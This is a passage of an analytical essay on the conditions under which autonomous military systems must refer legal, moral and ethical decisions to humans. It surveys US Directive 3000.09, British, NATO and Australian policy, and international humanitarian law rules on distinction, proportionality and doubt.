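# When Military Autonomy Needs Human Judgement: Legal, Moral and Ethical Triggers

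## The principle and the terms it relies on

Armed forces have long used machines to help find and attack targets, and machines are doing a growing share of this work. A military drone can fly a route, scan the ground, pick out shapes that match a vehicle and keep a camera on them with little help from its crew. An *autonomous weapon system* goes further and, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, officers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of this work a machine should do. One answer, found in various forms in military writing, is that machines may do the routine work but a person must judge any legal, moral or ethical question that arises.

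Dividing the work between machines and people is appealing because machines can search for longer and react faster, and most of what happens in a search raises no question worth stopping to consider. The few moments that do raise one go to a person who can weigh them and answer for the result. This works only if something brings those moments to the person's attention. A *trigger* is a condition that calls for human judgement before a system acts or continues, and much of the difficulty is in specifying the triggers.

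### Where the principle comes from

No single defence document states the whole principle; its parts are spread across several. The nearest to a complete statement comes from the American general Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the forces that defend North America against air and missile attack. On 13 February 2020 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that machines would do what they can and should do, and that the system would identify the areas where "humans have to be the ones ethically, morally making those decisions" (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Northern Command*, 2020). He called this arrangement "human on the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes his answer at length.

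That is thin support for a general rule. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that O'Shaughnessy wanted to automate the detection of incoming missiles and aircraft, which is very different from choosing targets on the ground. He also did not address the law.

The legal part is older, and British officers supplied much of it. In a 2003 article that DiNapoli also quotes, Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge argued that the law of armed conflict requires someone to assess whether the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate, and that the human at the end of the chain should make the last assessment. He wanted to keep in the loop "those who wrestle with ambiguity". The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) also cited ambiguity as a reason to keep people involved. It said that deciding who is a lawful target, and how much civilian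 harm is too much, was likely to need "sophisticated judgement" of a kind that is hard for machines. It therefore expected people to stay involved at key stages of any mission that releases weapons, apart from some niche tasks. The campaign group Drone Wars UK pointed out in *New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues* (2011) that the ministry was setting out such issues for the first time.

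The 2011 paper carried limited authority because it was a Joint Doctrine Note. Shields, a retired group captain, explains in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11* that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than endorsed doctrine so that they can appear in time. The drafters disclaimed any consensus. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence withdrew the note and dropped its conceptual parts, but kept the division of labour in the replacement. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) says that automation leaves crews more capacity for "the most important elements of the mission" and that people take part in all critical decisions. "Important" and "critical" are broader than "legal, moral or ethical", and they give a designer less guidance.

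Kuptel and Williams (2014) give more specific guidance in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, which reports the results of a NATO-led project to which the United Kingdom, the United States and five other countries contributed. They thought it essential that humans keep control of judgements about whether foreseen but unintended harm to civilians is permissible. They also advised commanders to require higher authority before a system performs certain types of task. Their guidance does not represent the official view of any state.

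These sources agree on the human role more than on the reason for it. The ministry's 2011 note bases it on competence. Its drafters thought that an aircraft which fired on the basis of its own sensors would be "entirely legal" if someone could show that it assessed the legal principles properly, and they expected people to stay involved until machines could do so. Kuptel and Williams also wrote "until", but they recorded another view, that human dignity permits only a human to kill a human intentionally. If the reason is competence, triggers should refer fewer questions to a person as machines improve, whereas if it is dignity, the decision to kill stays with a person however well the machine performs. The 2011 drafters reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence would arrive in more than five years and less than fifteen. That period ended in 2026, so anyone who relies on competence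 now has to show which judgements machines still get wrong.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role by a person's position relative to a "loop", meaning a decision process. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a road for military vehicles, and its software classifies a truck as military. The UK Ministry of Defence described a similar mission in 2011, in which an aircraft watches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor.

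With a *human in the loop*, the drone cannot attack until a person approves, so it sends its pictures to an operator and keeps circling. With a *human on the loop*, the drone may attack unless a supervisor intervenes. It might signal that it will fire in twenty seconds, and the supervisor can stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, the drone fires, whereas a drone with a human in the loop would not. With a *human out of the loop*, the drone attacks with no person able to approve or intervene at the time, perhaps because it has flown out of radio contact. DiNapoli takes similar definitions from a 2012 report by the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch.

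The labels are imprecise because they depend on which loop the speaker means. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a card from a training tool produced with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot establishes that a radar track is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the track and steers to it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but nobody is in the loop for the final guidance. Similarly, the commander who chose the road and the type of vehicle had, in a sense, made a decision about the truck before anyone saw it. The loop that matters for the principle is the decision to attack this particular truck.

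DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would abandon the "loop" vocabulary altogether. One of his complaints is that it sets no standard for the quality of the human contribution. An operator who approves every attack after a glance is as much "in the loop" as one who studies the pictures for ten minutes. The complaint is sound, but the terms still indicate whether a person has to act before the weapon fires, which is what matters for a trigger for human judgement.

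### Legal, moral and ethical questions

*International humanitarian law* (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war, and several of its rules apply to the drone's attack on the truck. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, so someone or something must establish that the truck is the enemy's and not a farmer's before the drone fires. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, so a bus behind the truck could make the attack unlawful. *Precautions in attack* require the attacker to verify the target, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Waiting for the bus to pass would be one precaution. Lawyers dispute how much of this the law allows a machine to do.

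A legal question is about what these and other rules require. A moral question is about what is right, and a lawful attack can still be wrong. Suppose the truck does belong to the enemy army, no civilians are near it, and its crew have spent the morning carrying villagers away from a flood. The law may well permit the attack, but a decent person might still hesitate. An ethical question, in the narrow sense, is about what the code of a profession or institution requires. An air force might teach its crews not to fire on targets of little value even when the law allows it, and a pilot who ignored that teaching would break the code but not the law.

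Defence writers rarely distinguish "moral" from "ethical". In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence used the single heading "Moral and Ethical Issues" and asked under it whether a legal action is also morally justified. Kuptel and Williams use "ethical" for both. They point out that legal and ethical judgements often overlap but can diverge, since a law that allows slavery is unethical and a lie can be unethical yet legal. Both examples concern right and wrong in general rather than a professional code. O'Shaughnessy used "morally" and "ethically" together without distinguishing them.

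The distinction is still useful because it affects who should answer. A legal question can be checked against written law and referred to a specialist, the military legal adviser. A professional code is also written down, and officers learn it. A moral question may have neither a text nor a specialist. Kuptel and Williams observe that informed legal opinions rely on specialist knowledge, whereas most people can reason well enough to identify an ethical problem. If they are right, the duty lawyer is the person to call about the bus, but has no special authority to judge the case of the crew who rescued the villagers.

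### Reserved decisions and referrals

A trigger can work in two ways. A *reserved decision* is a kind of decision commanders assign to a person in advance, whatever the system finds. The drone's orders might require a person to approve every attack within 500 metres of a village. In a *referral*, the system hands a decision to a person during an operation because a set condition arises. The drone might hold fire and refer the decision to a person whenever its software estimates a less than 90 per cent chance that a truck is military.

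Kuptel and Williams's advice about higher authority for certain tasks supports the use of reserved decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) offer a more general form of the idea, rejecting a single standard of human control for all weapons in favour of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part sets the kind of human control required. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a related idea, the "advance control directive", which people draw up before they deploy an autonomous system. A directive can settle a matter beforehand, whereas a reserved decision settles only who will decide, and that person may do so during the operation, with the possible target in view.

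Referral takes up a person's time only for the cases that seem to need it, but it relies on the machine to detect those cases. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) reproduces a demonstration of how this can fail. An image classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After changes to the pixels that were invisible to the human eye, it labelled the same photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The drone's 90 per cent rule would have referred the correct label to a person but not the incorrect one.

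Moral questions are harder for a machine to recognise than doubtful classifications. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that a school bus and a tank are the same to a robot, merely algorithms in a program. Such a machine will refer a school bus to a person only if someone has foreseen school buses and included them in the conditions for referral. Noticing that a situation raises a moral question itself requires moral judgement, and O'Shaughnessy's wording appears to leave that judgement to the machine.

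A referral can also arrive too late. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2018 that an automated system near its limits may require human attention at a moment of high stress, and pass the problem to someone who has not been following closely and has no time to understand it. Reserved decisions reduce both dangers. The drone needs only a map and its own position to apply the village rule, and the operator can see when it is approaching the village. But planners have to anticipate the village, and a broad reservation will send the operator many easy cases along with the hard ones.

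### Interrupting and answering

O'Shaughnessy wanted humans to be on the loop and to make the ethical and moral decisions. These aims fit together poorly because a supervisor on the loop can only interrupt. Suppose the drone detects the bus, flags it on the supervisor's screen and continues its countdown. If the supervisor is busy, the drone fires without anyone having judged whether the harm to the passengers would be excessive. A log of the attack would show that no one objected, but not that anyone approved.

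The supervisor is also badly placed to step in. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in 2011 that an operator who monitors an aircraft instead of controlling it directly knows less about what it is doing from moment to moment and may have several aircraft to watch.

Saying that a question needs judgement implies that the system waits for the answer, so the drone would have to change mode in flight. A person could stay on the loop while it searched the road and followed trucks, but would have to be in the loop for any attack that a trigger covered. The terms allow this, since *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* says that the level of human involvement can change during an operation. But "human on the loop" then describes only the part of the arrangement that matters less legally and morally.

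Waiting for a person to decide uses up the time O'Shaughnessy hoped to save. On the road, a pause may let a truck get away, and the consequences are worse when the target is an incoming mortar round. The UK Ministry of Defence accepted in 2011 that the automated systems then defending bases in Afghanistan against rockets and mortars left too little time for a person to start the response, and that the damage they prevented justified the collateral damage expected from their fire. Referring each decision to a person is impossible at that speed. A person has to consider the legal and moral questions earlier, including whose houses lie under the system's fire, when deciding whether to switch it to automatic.

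## What defence guidance requires of the human

Official guidance on autonomous weapons calls for human judgement mostly in general terms. American policy specifies who must approve a new type of weapon, but is much less specific about when a person must decide on a particular attack. The published British, NATO and Australian standards are even less specific.

### The American standard

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The department issued the first version in 2012. The directive's central requirement is that designers let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

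This is a rule about design. The armed drone searching a road for military trucks complies if its controls and the accompanying training let people exercise judgement. The rule does not require anyone to approve a particular attack. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when troops may use force.

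The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that human judgement here means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. On that reading, the commander who chose the road and the type of truck hours before the drone found anything may have supplied all the judgement the directive requires.

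The guidance gives designers firmer instructions about the controls. A trained operator must be able to see which actions the operator handles and which the system handles, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. These requirements help the operator intervene, but the operator still has to notice a reason to do so.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive is much more specific about approving weapons. Before formal development begins, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before the armed forces field it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. These approvals are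 reserved decisions, but they apply to a type of weapon rather than an individual attack.

At the development stage, the reviewers work mainly from designs and plans. They must verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgement, that its targeting logic and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence from demonstrations that the controls and training work, and from tests of the weapon under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures. Lawyers must also have finished a full review, and a monitoring regime must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

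A weapon that selects its own targets needs this review in most cases. The department exempts *semi-autonomous* weapons, which are meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. These weapons may still find and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. A drone is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a convoy on the screen and sends the drone after it, but autonomous if the commander tells it to attack any military truck on the road, because the directive does not count a general class or type of target as a specific group.

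The line is less clear once a target group starts to move. The Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they did, machines would be deciding which vehicles were part of the group a person had chosen. The group scattering would be a good condition for referral, but the directive does not name it.

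Classification also depends on what the department intends, not just on what the machine can do. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission under supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive requires senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but it exempts a weapon that has no mode "intended" to be autonomous. Regional commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. That rule matters a good deal when only a setting or an operating procedure keeps the person in the loop.

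Four kinds of use are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that arrive very fast or in great numbers, if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment;
- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, on the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

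The exemption for defending bases covers weapons such as the automatic guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, but not when the targets are people. Although the directive has no general rule about human targets, the same gun, under the same supervisor, would need senior approval if it selected and fired at attackers on foot.

An exempt weapon is excused only from the senior review. It must still meet the standard of human judgement and undergo testing and legal review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed aircraft or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. It therefore excludes a surveillance drone that finds the truck and reports it to a crew, as well as software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon system. Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional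 hearing worried about such software because it can shape a decision for which a person remains formally responsible. Human Rights Watch (2023) added that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in using armed drones.

A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. If they approved the drone for attacks on radar vehicles in open desert, using a modified version against trucks in a town would very probably require new reviews. Officials have to interpret "substantially", but they have a list of changes to check.

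The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The standard of human judgement still applies under a waiver, but the main senior check that a weapon meets it is removed. Human Rights Watch asked the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since acted on part of this request. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

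KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress. The auditors asked officials about ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Not all ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive. But it suggests that some projects may lack the monitoring the directive expects before fielding.

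### When a weapon must stop or ask

One requirement in the directive comes close to a referral. A weapon must complete its attack within limits of time, area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose the commander limits the drone to ten kilometres of road and two hours. The drone finds a truck and follows it until it turns off towards a farm outside the permitted area. The drone must then break off or ask permission to continue. A machine can readily apply this condition, as it can a rule about distance from a village.

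The requirement still falls short of the principle that a person judges legal and moral questions. The drone has two possible responses, and only one involves a person. It can comply by breaking off, without anyone considering the legal or moral question. That will often be the safer result, but it restricts the machine without getting a person's judgement.

The condition also does not cover the case that worried the British officers. If a bus pulls up behind the truck, on the permitted road and within the two hours, the attack is still within its limits of time and place. A commander could include the absence of civilian vehicles among the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that the directive mentions. The bus's arrival would then stop the attack, provided the drone could recognise a bus. But the directive does not require commanders to do this, so the legal content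 of the trigger depends on what each commander thought of beforehand.

Elsewhere, the directive counts unacceptable collateral damage as an "unintended engagement" and requires designers to reduce the likelihood of failures that lead to one. The department's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Both provisions would support a drone design that spares the bus, but neither specifies when the drone or its operator should stop and assess whether the expected harm is excessive.

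### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, updated in March, had listed no revision since January 2023. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and on 16 September Defense News was still citing the 2023 directive as the department's rule. The secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

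The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which a supervisor on the loop could do. If the department replaced human judgement with controllability as the test, being able to interrupt the drone would be enough, and nobody would have to decide about the bus. The memorandum does not order that change, but it also gives the drafters little reason to strengthen the human role.

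The hurry worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to deaths among civilians and friendly forces. He singled out the procedures that keep weapons within geographic limits and ensure that someone can terminate their use. These are the parts of the directive closest to a working trigger for human judgement, and losing them would probably matter more than losing the word "appropriate".

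Commentators also disagreed about the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that the revision would matter only if the department changed its definition of an autonomous weapon system. Just Security wanted officials to clarify the existing definitions and thought an overhaul unnecessary. The definition determines which weapons go to senior review, so if it were narrower, more weapons could avoid that review even if the procedure did not change.

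The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg News report, describes an unpublished version that officials approved in April 2026. Its drafters expect the armed forces to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and say the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. They acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but do not supply any.

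A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Taken literally, that goes further than the directive, which allows approval of weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. The official's assurance also depends on which decisions count as critical, a question the British also left open in their 2017 publication.

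Congress may settle part of this by statute. The reporters Katie O'Shaughnessy and Carsten Oyer (2026) explained in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill so that humans would retain authority over lethal force. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in the autumn that the Senate had not advanced it since.

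### The British standard

British policy has moved some way from the documents of 2011 and 2017, which expected people to take part in key or critical decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry allows a person either to supervise the weapon in real time or to exercise control by setting the limits within which it operates.

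The second form lets a person make all their decisions before the weapon encounters a target. For example, the ministry says a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react. Requiring real-time supervision in that case could lead to the crew's deaths. But the policy does not restrict preset limits to such emergencies. A commander who told the drone which road to search, for how long and for what type of vehicle might also have exercised control. A British weapon could therefore comply even if it chose its targets without anyone approving each strike, provided the ministry judged that its limits suited the context.

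The ministry also states that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The two positions are compatible because the ministry defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that attacks without context-appropriate human involvement. Under the American directive, the drone on the road would count as autonomous as soon as it selected its own trucks, but under the British definition it might not be fully autonomous. The ministry's assurance is therefore not a promise that a person will approve each attack.

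The policy does not specify any condition under which a decision must pass to a person during an attack, so it gives drone operators no help with such decisions. Officials have wide discretion to set the degree of autonomy and the type of human control case by case, but they must do so as systematically as in the legal reviews that all new British weapons undergo.

The rule about accepting a system into use is firmer. Nobody may deploy or use an AI system without clear lines of responsibility, and the *duty holder*, the person designated to carry that responsibility, should not accept it unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. A duty holder who doubted that the drone could tell a bus from an army truck would have grounds to refuse it, or to insist that a person approve every attack near a village. Unlike the general standard, this rule requires a particular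 person to exercise judgement before deployment, but it works only if that person knows enough about the system to recognise reasons for doubt.

The ministry's ethical principles also call the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential", but do not explain how someone can exercise it after setting the limits and losing contact with the system. A panel of outside experts, senior officials and officers advised the ministry on the principles but had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, where that question is hardest to answer.

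The ministry's 2024 Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, directs project teams on how to apply these principles. The ministry opened a review of its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, so the standard may change.

Meanwhile, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) commits more than £5 billion over four years to autonomous systems, including armed ground vehicles and fighter jets that fly alongside crewed aircraft. A further £1.8 billion goes to a "Digital Targeting Web" that will connect "sensors, deciders, and effectors" and speed up decisions on how to destroy a target. The plan's executive summary does not specify whether the deciders are people, and it sets no standard for human involvement, so designers still have to rely on the flexible wording of 2022.

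### NATO and Australia

In October 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI. One calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Its wording is very close to that of the US Department of Defense's ethical principles. Another, on governability, requires appropriate interaction between human and machine and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

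The principles make unintended behaviour a condition for human intervention. This helps if the drone starts to follow the wrong vehicle, but it helps less when the drone does exactly what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. The principles also leave each ally to decide who intervenes, which is hard to avoid in an alliance of states with different weapons and legal obligations. However, they give designers little that they can use as a trigger for intervention.

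In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the Australian government described a "system of control" built up in layers through design, legal review, testing, training, targeting procedures and rules of engagement. The final decision to fire is only one of several points at which people exercise control. This describes military practice more accurately than the image of a single operator pressing a button, and it explains how a force can control a missile that it cannot recall after launch.

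Dividing human judgement into layers can also hide a gap. The reviewer may assume that the commander will keep the drone away from villages, while the commander assumes that the reviewer approved it for use near them. Both have then exercised some judgement, but nobody has considered the bus. Australia's approach leaves specific conditions to the orders for each operation, so it works as a safeguard only if those orders assign each question to a specific layer.

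No international rule fills these gaps. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that a United Nations conference in November 2026 agreed only on two more years of talks.

### The dispute over flexible wording

Critics of the American standard object that "appropriate" gives a crew nothing to check. Just Security notes that the term has no formal or agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague. "Context-appropriate" is open to the same objection. Suppose the drone destroys both the truck and the bus. The commander could claim that choosing the road was an appropriate exercise of judgement, and nothing in the standard would contradict this. Investigators might still conclude that the attack broke the law, but they could not show that anyone had skipped a required decision.

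In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the American government argued that "appropriate" is flexible because there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon.

This is a convincing argument against a single rule. Requiring a person to approve every shot would suit a drone that can circle over a road for an hour, but a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles might be sunk while waiting for approval. A rule loose enough to let the ship defend itself in time would do very little to protect the passengers on the bus.

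But a critic can accept all this and still ask for triggers, because rules can vary between weapons and still be definite for each one. The directive's exemption for defending bases, for example, depends on whether an operator supervises, whether the targets are equipment and what kind of attack the weapon must stop. Officials can check these conditions instead of judging whether senior review would be "appropriate". Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend "if-then" rules of this kind. The department wrote these rules to decide who reviews a weapon, and it could write similar ones to decide who approves an attack.

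Defenders of the flexible wording argue more persuasively that such detail belongs in lower-level orders, and they read "appropriate" as an instruction to work it out there. Rules of engagement can change from one operation to the next, and a trigger that suits a desert may be useless in a city. The directive requires operators to follow those rules, and it also requires training and tactics for each weapon.

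That is a reasonable way to organise policy, provided somebody works them out. Before a weapon is approved, the directive requires reviewers to verify that the weapon, its training and its procedures allow appropriate judgement, but it does not require them to check that the procedures list the circumstances in which the weapon has to wait for a person. Adding that check would keep the flexibility the government wants, since each list could differ. It would also give investigators a list to compare with what the crew did.

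Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such lists already exist. DefenseScoop describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a drone will not fire within 500 metres of a village would station forces there. But the department can keep the triggers secret by classifying them, so the need for secrecy does not justify leaving them unwritten. Congress could examine them in private, and it already requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

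More definite wording would still need interpretation. "Specific target group" is one of the directive's more precise terms and comes with examples, but it does not settle what the drones may do once the tanks have scattered. A written trigger can reduce the number of cases that depend on someone's sense of what is appropriate, but it cannot eliminate them.

The table compares the standards and the triggers they name.

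| Document | Standard for the human role | Named trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09: attacks | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | The weapon cannot finish within its set time, area or other limits | The operator, unless the weapon breaks off |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09: new weapons | Reviewers verify that the weapon allows such judgment | The weapon will select and attack targets itself and no exemption applies, or an approved weapon changes substantially | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at each stage; the deputy secretary may waive review |
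| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 policy | Context-appropriate human involvement, by live supervision or preset limits | None during an attack; before use, doubt that control matches the risks | Officials case by case; the duty holder before accepting a system |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | Unintended behaviour by the system | Left to each member state |
| Australian paper, 2019 | Layers of control from design to use | None in common; left to the orders for each operation | Different people at each layer |

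## Identifying the legal questions that need a person

Planners can draw on the law for many of the conditions that policy leaves them to write. The most detailed rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but its central rules on attack are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

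Almost all of these rules require the attacker to check or refrain from something, so they suggest points at which the drone on the road should stop and wait for a person. Some rules depend mainly on a fact that a sensor might establish, such as whether an object is a rocket launcher. Others depend on an evaluation that better images do not settle, such as whether the harm to a busload of passengers would be excessive. Most rules involve both.

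| Rule in Additional Protocol I | Trigger it suggests | What a sensor might establish | What a person has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about status: Articles 50(1), 52(3), 57(2)(a)(i) | Confidence falls below a set level, or the target is military only because of how someone uses it | Type of vehicle, presence of a weapon | Whether the use is military; how much doubt is acceptable |
| Surrender, wounds and bailing out: Articles 41 and 42 | A sign of surrender or incapacity, or a parachute | White flag, raised hands, lack of movement | Whether the person has really stopped fighting |
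| Special protection: Articles 12, 15, 21, 53, 54 and 56 | A medical emblem, visible patients, or a site on a protected list | Emblem, position on a map | Whether the protection has lapsed |
| Expected civilian harm: Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(ii) and (iii), 57(3) | Any civilian or civilian object within reach of the weapon's effects | Number, distance, likely blast damage | Whether the harm is excessive and whether another method would reduce it |
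| Changed circumstances: Article 57(2)(b) | The scene no longer matches the one the commander approved | New arrivals, movement, a lost track | Whether the attack is still lawful |

### Doubt about the target

Article 52(2) limits attacks on objects to military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful.

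Suppose the drone's orders allow attacks on mobile rocket launchers. A launcher is a military objective by nature, and lawyers can settle that for the whole class before the mission. The remaining question is whether the object on the road is a launcher or a lorry. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies to this question because the duty attaches to the specific object, not the category. The number of axles, the shape of the launch tubes and the heat of the engine can all help to settle it. This is a question of fact, though it has legal consequences, and a good enough sensor might identify the object as well as a person could.

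The truck is a harder case because armies sell old trucks to farmers, so the software may identify the model correctly and still be wrong about the target. An ordinary delivery lorry also becomes a military objective by use if it is carrying ammunition to the front. The lorry looks the same on camera whatever it is carrying, so to tell the difference, someone has to know where it came from, who is driving it and what the enemy is doing nearby.

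The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Its representative told the UN talks in September that other military objectives carry a much higher risk of having become civilian by the time the weapon strikes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A planner can use the same distinction to reserve decisions for a person without waiting for a treaty. The drone could attack launchers within its other limits, but a person would approve every attack on something that is military only by use, purpose or location.

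For people, the equivalent question is whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection for as long as they do so. A man digging beside the road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. A sensor can detect the spade and the hole, but his legal protection depends on why he is digging. According to Sari, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the particular person's identity and activity before an attack on these grounds.

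Two further provisions deal with doubt. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for homes, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, and states disagree. The United Kingdom applies the presumption only where the doubt is "substantial", according to Sari, while Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States asks for an honest belief in good faith and rules out attacks based on speculation.

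These standards are not percentages, but a drone has to be programmed with one. A programmer who took the Norwegian wording literally would let it fire at 51 per cent, while one who followed the French wording would set a much higher threshold. The American scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, whose view Sari prefers, think it is a mistake to look for one correct threshold, because the acceptable level of doubt depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk a misidentification would create. If they are right, the 90 per cent rule cannot be a permanent setting. Someone has to choose the figure for the mission, and that choice is an evaluation, even though the drone can apply the result mechanically. That person also needs to know how often the software is wrong when it reports 90 per cent, because software can be confident and wrong, like the classifier that mistook a panda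 for a gibbon.

### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. It protects people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

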